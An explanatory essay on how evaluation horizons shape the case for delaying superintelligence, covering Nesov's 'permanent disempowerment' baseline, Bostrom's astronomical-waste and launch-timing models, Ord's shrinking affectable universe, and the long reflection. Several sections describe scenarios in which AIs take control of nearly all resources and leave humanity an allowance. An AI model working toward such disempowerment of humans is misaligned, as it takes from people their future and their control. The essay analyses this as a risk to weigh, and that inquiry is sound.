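# How far ahead to look when deciding humanity's share of resources after advanced AI

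## The question and the terms it needs

Humans now control nearly all the land, energy and material in use on Earth. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that is more intelligent than people might come to control most of the resources civilisation ever uses, first on Earth and later around other stars. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how fast to build such AI, and much of their disagreement comes from how far ahead each of them looks. Building it quickly could bring new medicines and great wealth within a decade but permanently leave humanity with a tiny share of the universe. Protecting a larger share could delay those benefits until everyone now alive has died.

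In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov wrote that most arguments about how fast to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) "operate on the wrong timescale". AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can, including developing further technology without them. Nesov thinks that AGIs built on the current path would probably keep humanity alive and comfortable, on a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. Even if they handed over that fraction within ten years, he argues, humanity could have had far more by waiting, "perhaps igniting the intelligence explosion in as little as 1,000 years". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Nesov considers 1,000 years a short time because he compares it with the life of galaxy clusters, whose parts can still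 exchange signals after trillions of years.

### Horizon, deadline and delay

"Timescale" can mean three easily confused things here. The evaluation horizon is how far into the future a person counts the consequences of a choice. The deadline is the date by which someone has to act. The delay is how long the project waits. A long horizon does not imply a long delay, because someone who cares about the next billion years may still be in a hurry.

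Concern for the very distant future can still call for immediate action. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will strike Earth in eighteen months. Someone who cares above all about the next billion years has good reason to fund a deflection mission this year. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) rejects such long-range reasoning about AI but accepts it in this case, because an impact could plausibly end the chance of complex life ever spreading from Earth.

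A short horizon does not always call for haste either. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Even if the patient cares only about his own remaining years, he may delay the operation for a while in the hope of a more skilful surgeon.

Nesov's sentence mixes time frames. His complaint about the "wrong timescale" concerns the horizon, which for him runs to trillions of years, while the 1,000 years are a delay. His deadline is close, since he thinks humanity's position changes as soon as the first AGIs exist. A reader can accept the horizon but reject the delay, perhaps because she doubts that any ban would last a thousand years.

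### What there is to share

Nesov thinks the usual way of measuring a share of resources, in money or the goods and services it buys, fails for superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). A superintelligence with mature technology could make whatever physics allows, so know-how and infrastructure would no longer be scarce, but matter would be. He holds that the only long-run constraints are the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe.

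These limits restrict the lives anyone could lead because a given amount of matter supports only so much computing. Signals take years to pass between stars, so a mind that needs its parts in close contact can use only the matter that fits around a single star. Much later the stars burn out, and any civilisation has to live on what it has stored. A small holding then limits how long a civilisation of a given size can last and how far any individual in it can grow.

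The total is finite, too. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the name "affectable universe" to the region that something leaving Earth today at up to the speed of light could ever reach. Space between groups of galaxies keeps stretching, and beyond a certain distance it stretches too fast for light ever to close the gap. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. The universe that astronomers can observe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and volume goes with the cube of the radius:

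(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045

Less than 5% of the galaxies now visible are therefore within reach. Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he notes that a different model would need a new calculation. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, a figure he takes from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in this region that a civilisation could eventually use. It shrinks a little every year, so waiting means losing some of it.

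Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains figures that allow a rough comparison between Earth and the accessible universe. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for the billion years it may stay habitable, they would live 10¹⁸ years in total. Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans across the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years. On these numbers, a humanity that kept only Earth would have one part in 10¹⁶ of the life that was possible. Bostrom's lower bound for minds running on computers is 10⁵⁴ years of experience.

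Humanity's share is the fraction of all usable resources controlled by humans and the successors they would endorse. Nesov expects that humanity's distant future may contain few or no biological humans, and he counts whatever minds grow out of present civilisation. He leaves out alien AIs unless humanity's successors would, on reflection, accept them as a good part of that future.

### Surviving with very little

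Nesov's post *Levels of Doom* splits the "doom" often discussed in AI risk into extinction and permanent disempowerment. In extinction, nobody is left. Under permanent disempowerment, humanity survives, perhaps in great comfort, but never controls more than a small share of resources. The good outcome, which Nesov calls eutopia, requires that biological humans have the resources and freedom to become more-than-human beings themselves if they choose, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A world doesn't qualify if the AIs let a few former humans grow powerful but keep them in ornamental roles, or if people die of old age against their will.

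Humanity could be permanently disempowered and still live pleasantly, because providing pleasant lives would take few of an AI's resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in a shell of solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth.

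Yudkowsky draws a pessimistic conclusion from the figure. He compares asking for the gap to asking a man with $170 billion to send you $77, which in real life the man refuses to do. The small size of the request helps only if the AI cares at least slightly about the people who need the sunlight. Nesov agrees that his own forecast depends on this. He argues that humans would probably not let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took trivial resources and was completely safe, and he thinks training on human writing might plausibly give AIs a similar attitude. Like Nesov, Zvi Mowshowitz treats disempowerment as the baseline in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

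How far ahead we look can change whether we judge an outcome to be good. Nesov observes that people who talk of doom rarely say when to judge the outcome. For example, ten billion healthy, prosperous people could be living in 2150 on an allowance from AIs that own everything else. That looks like a triumph over a century, but if the allowance never grows, humanity loses nearly everything it could have had over a trillion years.

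Barnett argued that the loss would not necessarily be bad. Replying in January 2025 to Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he compared humanity to the aristocracy in the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost relative power as a class, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, since the world is not zero-sum. The comparison is fair while total resources are growing. It applies less well to the stage that worries Nesov, when every reachable galaxy has an owner and one party can gain matter only if another gives it up.

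It is also unclear how much power humanity would have to lose to count as disempowered. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates several senses of disempowerment and finds that the most radical require extremely strong AI empowerment. He regards the case for expecting such empowerment as speculative. Permanent disempowerment in Nesov's sense is surely among the radical kinds, so Nesov's "baseline" is a forecast that needs defending.

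Is permanent disempowerment an existential risk? In 2013, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with premature extinction, or with a drastic and irreversible loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The word "premature" matters because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the universe's eventual heat death makes extinction certain, so the catastrophe is that it comes early. Bostrom's definition also covers a humanity that survives but stagnates permanently.

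Whether the term "existential risk" covers a comfortable humanity living on an allowance depends on who counts as "humanity". Bostrom meant all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include AIs. If AIs filled the galaxies with flourishing minds of their own, one could say under his definition that this life had fulfilled its potential. On Nesov's narrower reading, humanity would have lost almost all of its potential. The narrower reading suits a question about humanity's share. It defines an existential risk as a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential of humans and the successors they would endorse.

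### Which machines the argument is about

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither had offered a definition or a test.

The omission matters because the definitions in use differ widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly matching the median human. A definition common in expert surveys requires machines to be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences. A system could match the median human and still need human engineers to design its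 successor. Nesov is concerned with AIs that can design their successors without human engineers and go on to develop technology without limit, up to and including superintelligence. An announcement of AGI in some looser sense would not establish that such AIs exist.

The question also requires distinguishing AGI from superintelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for often using the terms interchangeably, which obscures a period between the two that could matter a great deal. In Nesov's view, the first AGIs could transform the world without being smarter than the smartest people, because they would think faster, pool what they learn and copy themselves easily. But they might also hesitate to build something far more intelligent than themselves that they could not trust, so he allows that superintelligence might arrive decades after it became technically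 possible. One commenter on his post found this unlikely and expected any true AGI to go ahead and build it. A rapid intelligence explosion could make the period very short, leaving less time to bargain over shares.

### Whose lives count

A horizon sets how far ahead to look, but not whose lives to count. Bostrom distinguishes two standards for deciding whose lives count. A person-affecting view considers how things go for particular people, here those already alive. An impersonal view also gives full weight to people whose existence depends on what we do now. Death from disease and old age matters a great deal on the person-affecting view, while existential risk dominates the impersonal one because nearly all the people who could ever live are in the future.

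The person-affecting view is only loosely tied to a short horizon, though treating the two as equivalent usually does little harm. Bostrom estimates that if AI-driven medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Someone who cared only about people now alive would then have good reason to care what the world is like in the year 3000. Conversely, someone may give future generations full weight but still set the distant future aside because they think nobody can predict how present choices will affect it.

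### Four positions

Nesov thinks humanity should be ready to wait centuries before building superintelligence, because humanity's share of the cosmic endowment matters far more than an early start. A second position is that superintelligence should come within years, even at considerable risk. Bostrom works this position out for people now alive, but warns in his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would need other factors too. Barnett would judge AI policy by its near-term effects, the only ones he thinks anyone can forecast with much reliability. The fourth position is that the next few decades will settle the centuries after them, through some lock-in that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely. On this view, the people who look furthest ahead have the most urgent deadlines.

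## The case for waiting centuries before building superintelligence

The best-known argument for waiting was originally an argument for moving quickly. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom observed that stars are radiating their energy into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives, so every second before such a civilisation exists is a loss, which Bostrom tried to quantify.

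### What a second of delay costs

His estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and he takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. Engineers have sketched a planet-sized computer that would run on the output of one star and perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If a computer can have a mind by doing what a brain does, the supercluster could support this many minds at once:

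10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each potential person would live for a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century contains about three billion seconds, so a one-second delay prevents 10²⁹ lives, in Bostrom's rounded figure. Both figures count people who could have existed but never will, rather than deaths.

Many readers will doubt that a computer could have experiences, so Bostrom repeated the calculation for biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

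On either figure, bringing technology forward by one second looks better than almost anything else a philanthropist could do. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize total wellbeing, therefore seems bound to push for the fastest possible progress.

### Why risk outweighs delay

Bostrom rejected that conclusion because an existential catastrophe would remove nearly all of the future and a delay only a small part. Galaxies last for billions of years, and he thought people could realistically shift the date of expansion only by years or decades. He therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

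The working is short. Suppose a civilisation spread across the stars would produce the same amount of good every year for a billion years. One extra percentage point of probability that it comes about is then worth 1% of those years:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom wrote "over" ten million years because galaxies last longer than a billion years. The break-even delay is also longer because waiting loses nothing in the futures where humanity dies out before expanding. If a delay raises humanity's chance of surviving to expand from 50% to 51%, it can last almost twenty million years and still be worthwhile.

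By the same calculation, the 1,000-year delay that Nesov has in mind is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chances by one in a million.

Bostrom's argument gives full weight to people who may never exist, and to wellbeing however late it comes. He thought it could still hold with some discounting of later wellbeing, though a high enough discount rate would drastically shorten the wait. He added that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to put much more weight on speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit.

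The 2003 paper did not recommend postponing superintelligence for centuries. To get from Bostrom's calculation to Nesov's conclusion, one must also assume that humanity would probably lose most of the cosmic endowment by building AGI soon, that waiting would improve the odds, and that the loss of humanity's share is a loss of value. Someone who expects AIs to use the galaxies equally well will reject the last assumption.

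### Galaxies slipping out of reach

If humanity waits, it loses territory as well as energy. Ord explains that the affectable universe shrinks because the distances light must cross keep growing, so light that leaves later can't reach as many galaxies. A flash of light that left this spot at the Big Bang could eventually reach galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away. It has already covered 46.4 billion of those light years, so a flash that leaves today can reach only galaxies within the remaining 16.5 billion. For a flash that leaves next year, that limit will be about one light year shorter.

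Taking a small fraction off the radius takes about three times that fraction off the volume:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion a year, the figure he gave in *The precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. In absolute terms, the loss is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord thinks the proportion is what matters, and it stays small for a very long time. The table gives his estimates of the loss, plus a 1,000-year row calculated at the same yearly rate. The last column shows what share of the galaxies still within reach would equal a tenth of those within reach today.

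| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost | Later share equal to 10% today |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 10.000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 10.002% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 10.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 10.2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 50% |

After about 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

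By waiting 1,000 years, humanity would lose about three thousand galaxies out of many billions. Suppose its expected share of the cosmic endowment is 0.1 if it builds superintelligence now. Waiting would make up for that loss if it raised the share to 0.10000002. Any noticeable improvement from a millennium of preparation would be far larger than that.

Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies reachable at the speed of light, five times Nesov's four billion. Nesov's figure comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far self-copying probes could travel from Earth. It puts 116 million galaxies within range of probes launched at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%.

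Two differences account for nearly all of the gap between four billion and 20 billion galaxies, and the last 1% of speed explains very little of it. First, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them. Their fastest probe gets about 13.3 billion light years, so it can reach only about half the volume that light can. Ord allows for ships that stop on the way and accelerate again. Second, Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord counts 400 billion of all kinds.

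The disagreement about speed hardly affects the case for patience, because Ord finds that a given delay loses much the same proportion at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

But ship speed does affect how many resources a civilisation can reach. On Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers, going from half the speed of light to 99% multiplies the reachable resources about 36 times, so a civilisation with slow ships should be willing to spend a million years designing faster ones. This is a good reason to delay departure, but a much weaker reason to postpone superintelligence, which might design the faster ships very quickly.

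### Arriving sooner and arriving somewhere better

Bostrom's argument depends on the difference between changing when things happen and changing what happens. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord expresses this difference mathematically. He draws humanity's future as a curve whose height is the amount of good humanity is producing at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future.

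An "advancement" slides the curve to the left, so that everything happens a little earlier. Suppose something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the Sun. Sliding the curve then removes a short stretch at today's level and adds an equally long stretch at the final level:

gain ≈ (final level − present level) × time gained

The length of the future doesn't appear in this formula, so a year's head start is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, provided it ends up at the same level.

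An "enhancement" raises the whole curve by some proportion. If it makes every future moment 1% better, it adds 1% to the value of the whole future, so the gain is larger if the future is longer. Reducing a near-term existential risk works the same way, because it multiplies the expected value of the whole future. Ord calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, as a typical species does, getting everywhere one year sooner is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

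Ord treats a delay as a negative advancement. If humanity spends most of a billion-year future at a high plateau, a 1,000-year delay loses about one part in a million of the future's value, which matches the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*. If the future lasts only a million years, the loss rises to one part in a thousand. It would be larger still if life were improving steeply until the end, because a delay removes the best years.

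The result changes if humanity's own progress determines when civilisation ends. Perhaps some invention will destroy civilisation whenever people make it. Speeding up progress then only brings the end closer, and a delay is a small gain because people get some extra years at the present level and lose nothing later.

Humanity would get only that small gain from waiting 1,000 years and then building the same uncontrollable AGI it could have built at the start. Ord argues that an improvement has lasting value only if it would not have happened anyway. Waiting therefore matters on the cosmic scale only if it changes who ends up controlling the galaxies and the new division lasts. Anyone who favors a long delay has to explain what humanity would do with the time.

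### What the centuries would be for

The obvious use of the extra time is to work out how to build AI that stays on humanity's side. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, doubts that this would be enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that humans are themselves unsafe as builders and overseers of powerful AI, and as the source of its values. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realising it, want status more than they admit, and are easily misled by flattery or clever arguments. He proposes a long effort to correct these flaws before anyone builds superintelligence, and warns that it may fail.

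Dai offered his proposal as an alternative to the "long reflection", an older idea that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill developed. In the long reflection, humanity would first reduce existential risk almost to nothing, then take its time deciding what kind of future is best. Until it had decided, it would put off large-scale action and choices it could not reverse, such as settling other galaxies.

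MacAskill's main reason for waiting is humanity's record of moral mistakes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his early remarks on the subject. In one interview, he pointed to Aristotle, a brilliant man who cared deeply about ethics but defended slavery. He argued that people today are probably making similarly serious mistakes, and that a civilisation that expanded now would carry those mistakes with it.

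Proposals for how long the reflection should last vary by a factor of several thousand. Ord guessed centuries or more in *The Precipice*. MacAskill imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years, which he compared to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford suggested tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill mentioned a million in another interview. In a 2026 reply to Dai, Ord said that thousands of years would be ideal and treated millions as an upper bound, because the number of galaxies lost to delay starts to become significant beyond that point.

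These numbers show how long humanity could wait given cosmic limits. Nobody has derived them from an estimate of how fast moral understanding improves, so they don't show how much time people need.

The reflection supports Nesov only if it comes before superintelligence. Ord told Dai that he had always meant it to come before, and that he believed MacAskill had too. In the meantime, Ord would have humanity develop narrower tools, such as theorem provers and Wikipedia. MacAskill's interviews are less clear about the order. They describe a civilisation with vast intelligence and an economy run by AIs, in which the AIs supply philosophical arguments and people judge the arguments. That description is compatible with building superintelligence soon.

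The essay *For A Deep Reflection* agrees that humanity should think hard before settling the universe, but holds that AI could soon get more thinking done in a few years than people would in 1,000. If so, the need for reflection is a reason to postpone settling space, but not to postpone AI for centuries. Dai's list of human weaknesses is a good answer to this, because people who fall for clever arguments are poorly placed to check the moral philosophy of something much cleverer than they are. MacAskill himself said it would be reckless to tell AIs to find out what is right and then do it. The essay's plan works only if the AIs are already trustworthy, and the reason for waiting was that nobody yet knows how to make them so.

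Other critics doubt that waiting would improve anybody's judgement. *the long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the concern that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argued that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against the world, so it would be better to expand and reflect at the same time.

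The strength of this objection depends on what the reflection would forbid. The best-known attack is *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) by the economist Robin Hanson, and Ord complains that it attacks a proposal nobody had made. Neither Ord nor MacAskill wants to halt all new technology until the reflection is over. They would delay a few radical steps, including superintelligence, and let ordinary science and politics continue. That largely answers the worry about stagnation, but not the worry about untested reasoning, because humanity has no experience with the steps Ord would delay.

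Arden Koehler asked Ord, on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whether a long reflection would turn out to be ordinary politics, with all its tribalism. Ord conceded that present political debate falls well short of what he had in mind. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, and thinks humanity would have to try very hard to reach them. He is optimistic because, he told Dai, moral thinking improved a great deal over the last three thousand years even though few people were free to do any. Dai also puts his hope in this progress, but he calls it mysterious, and it is risky to rely on a process that nobody understands. A commenter on Dai's post added that slightly different versions of the same reflection might reach very different conclusions.

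Lukas Gloor, a researcher who gives priority to preventing suffering, raises an objection more directly relevant to what people should do now. He thinks a future in which wise and careful people reflect for centuries has already avoided most of the bad outcomes, and that we should worry about the futures in which events run out of control before any such people are in charge. A plan for the long reflection doesn't help with those futures unless it includes a way to reach it. This seems right to me as a criticism of the long reflection as a plan, but it doesn't weaken the case for delay, since a delay would be one way of keeping events under control.

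### What could go wrong during the wait

So far the price of waiting has looked absurdly low. Three things might raise it.

Bostrom's original complaint about delay was that the stars are already burning. Ord calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation that could extract energy from the rest would barely miss what they had already radiated. Matter falling into a black hole, for example, gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. Ord also mentions a proposal that a patient civilisation should save its energy, because the universe is cooling and computing takes less energy when it is colder. Other physicists have questioned how much this would help. Even a civilisation that could use only starlight would still have plenty left, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

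Waiting could lose humanity more resources if rival civilisations exist. Nesov expects all mature civilisations to have equally good technology, so territory would go to whoever arrived first. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that civilisations that start early can claim a much larger part of the universe. *Space races*, a later report, examines how to settle galaxies quickly enough to get there before a competitor.

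By a rough estimate, humanity would lose little territory by waiting 1,000 years, even if it had rivals. The estimate ignores the expansion of space and assumes that rivals on every side start a billion light years away, and that both they and humanity spread at nearly the speed of light. If they set out at the same time, they meet halfway, 500 million light years from Earth. If humanity leaves 1,000 years late, they meet 500 light years closer to Earth. Humanity then loses about 0.0003% of its territory, fifteen times what it would lose to receding galaxies.

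The exception would be a rival close enough to reach Earth during the wait. Humanity might have almost no warning. Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would have come halfway to us before we could see it, and a faster one would arrive sooner after we first saw it. Still, a rival is unlikely to arrive in any particular 1,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three quarters of the Milky Way's stars suitable for complex life are older than the Sun. Civilisations that arose around them would probably be millions or billions of years ahead of humanity or behind it, so a delay of 1,000 years would rarely decide who came first.

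Rivals on Earth are a more serious problem for a plan to wait. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. Once civilisation had that much energy, a single faction that refused to wait could claim the galaxies everyone else was saving. AGI is another local rival, and Nesov wants a pause largely because AGI would compete with humanity for the same matter from the same starting point.

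Humanity could also die out while it waits. The million-year lifespan that Ord gives for a typical species implies a hazard rate (the chance per year of catastrophe, given survival so far) of about one in a million. Over 1,000 years, that gives about a 0.1% chance of extinction, which is 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. The figure is crude, and probably too high for a species that can deflect asteroids and grow food on every continent, but it shows that the 0.00002% break-even point is far too favorable to waiting. At a hazard rate of one in a million a year, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out during a million-year reflection. This is why advocates of the long reflection want to drive existential risk almost to zero before it starts.

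Humanity may well be in more danger from itself than from nature. The table shows how different hazard rates affect a 1,000-year wait. It assumes that a superintelligence on humanity's side would end the hazard, because a danger that would continue even with superintelligence is no reason to build it sooner.

| Hazard rate while waiting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Improvement in the odds needed to justify the wait |
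|---|---|---|
| Zero (only galaxies lost) | 100% | 0.00002% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 90.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 36.8% | 172% |

The improvements in the last column are proportional, so in the third row a rise from a 20% chance of a good outcome to 22.1% would be enough. Someone who expects AGI to leave humanity with almost nothing will easily believe that ten centuries of work could achieve this. The last row requires a much larger improvement. Someone who thinks humanity already has a 40% chance of doing well could not gain by waiting at that level of risk, because even guaranteed success at the end would leave the overall chance below 37%. Nesov thinks the actual risk would be low, arguing that nearly all the danger over such a period is man-made and that a world able to enforce a pause on AI could control the other man-made dangers too.

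## The case for acting within years, for the sake of people now alive

Everyone now alive would die long before a 1,000-year wait ended. Those deaths count for very little in the calculations that favor such a wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves aside the future generations that dominated his 2003 paper and asks when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people count.

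He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that the rest of us will die within decades. Superintelligence might cure our diseases and return old people to youthful health. He therefore rejects the common comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette because, unlike refusing to play roulette, refusing to build superintelligence would still leave us to die of something else. He told a critic that the person-affecting view might be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications were worth working out.

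### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, life expectancy would be the 1,400 years that follow from giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

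(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

When a commenter read this as a claim that a 97% risk of extinction would be acceptable, Bostrom replied that putting it that way would risk being highly misleading, since the model shows only what happens to an average. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out at 42 years, but few people would give up 40 fairly secure years for it. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer.

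The threshold depends heavily on what medicine achieves. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33%.

"Risk" in these models means the risk that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might leave many people alive. The tolerable probability of building one could therefore be higher than 97%, plausibly even 100%. He and Nesov disagree most on this point. If humanity lost the galaxies to AIs but people stayed healthy for 1,400 years, Nesov would call the outcome permanent disempowerment, though it could count as a success in Bostrom's calculation.

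### When to stop waiting

The timing model adds the missing option. Safety research may make a launch next year less dangerous than a launch today, but some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom balances the two effects with four quantities:

- m₀ is the hazard rate of death before AGI, 1/40 or 0.025 a year.
- m₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007 a year.
- s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
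- ρ is the discount rate for pure time preference, which means caring less about wellbeing only because it comes later.

Someone with a constant hazard rate m can expect to live another 1/m years. Discounting at rate ρ reduces the value of later years just as an extra chance of death would, so the discounted value of that life is 1/(m + ρ). If the hazard rate after a successful launch is m₁, the launch is worth V = 1/(m₁ + ρ) discounted years to each person.

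Suppose the system is ready and the risk of catastrophe is currently p. Waiting one more year brings a year of ordinary life and a safer launch:

gain = 1 + s × p × V

But a person might die during that year, and those who survive get the benefits a year later:

cost = (m₀ + ρ) × (1 − p) × V

While the risk is high, the gain exceeds the cost and it pays to wait. The best time to launch is when the two are equal. Substituting for V and rearranging gives the level of risk at which to launch:

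p = (m₀ − m₁) / (s + m₀ + ρ)

At a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, this is

(0.0250 − 0.0007) / (0.1054 + 0.0250 + 0.0300) ≈ 0.15

So people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 15%. This takes ln(initial risk / threshold) / s years, which is 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20% and 11.3 years if it starts at 50%. Both figures match the waits in Bostrom's appendix.

The 97% figure is a special case of this rule, with no safety progress and no discounting, in which the formula reduces to 1 − m₁/m₀. With 10% yearly safety progress and still no discounting, the threshold falls to 19% because waiting makes a launch safer.

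People who care less about the future should launch later, because discounting shrinks the gain from a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much without discounting.

The table shows Bostrom's waits at the 3% rate, with the threshold that the rule gives for each row.

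| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | None | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 43% | None | 142 years | 612 years |
| 1% | 37% | None | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

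Most of the waits in the lower half of the table last a few years. Rapid progress makes a launch safe quickly, and if the risk starts low, slow progress isn't worth waiting for. Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and progress is neither too fast nor too slow. His conclusion holds well without discounting, but at a 3% discount rate, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year already calls for a wait of 29 years.

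### The 142-year wait

According to the table, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, even people who care only about those now alive should wait 142 years. This result seems consistent with Nesov's view.

The agreement is superficial, because nobody now alive would live to see the launch. At these settings, an immediate launch is worth about 16 discounted years of life per person, and never launching is worth about 18. Launching after 142 years adds less than an hour of discounted life to the value of never launching, so the two options are effectively the same in the model.

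This answer also depends heavily on how good life after AGI is assumed to be. If it were twice as good as life now, the best wait would drop from 142 years to zero. Nesov would wait for centuries because he cares so much about the distant future, whereas people with the preferences modeled here would wait because they care too little about it to accept the risk.

### How many people die during the wait

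The short waits also depend on the simplifying assumption of a constant hazard rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die every year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come later than in the model because most people are young or middle-aged.

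This matters because the harm of waiting another year depends on how many people will die in that year. With the actual death rate, 10% yearly safety progress and a 3% discount rate, the threshold is about 5% instead of 15%. It would rise again as today's population aged. Even so, the model overstates the case for haste, and the best waits are probably several years longer than those in Bostrom's table. They are still far shorter than a century when safety work is going well.

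### A better life as well as a longer one

Superintelligence might also make each year of life better, which is a reason to launch sooner. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk reaches 25%, if life after AGI is twice as good. Starting from a 50% risk, that means waiting 6.7 years, compared with 11.3 years if life is no better. If life is ten times as good, the wait is 4.1 years.

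Further improvements to life after the launch make little difference, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy them, and waiting improves their chances. Even an infinitely good life would raise the threshold only to 34%, which leaves a wait of about three and a half years.

If life after AGI is sufficiently better than life now, a higher discount rate also means an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people don't want to put off something much better than what they have. At 10% yearly progress, this reversal happens once life after AGI is about 23% better than life now.

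People's reluctance to gamble with their lives, however, favors a longer wait. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each additional year somewhat less than the one before, using a figure from studies of how people value length of life. For a 50% starting risk and a life twice as good, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even after that wait, the launch would carry a 21% risk of killing everyone.

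### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would more likely fall in bursts, because researchers can learn much more from a finished AGI than from its weaker predecessors. He divides the time before full deployment into Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is technically ready, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause after that.

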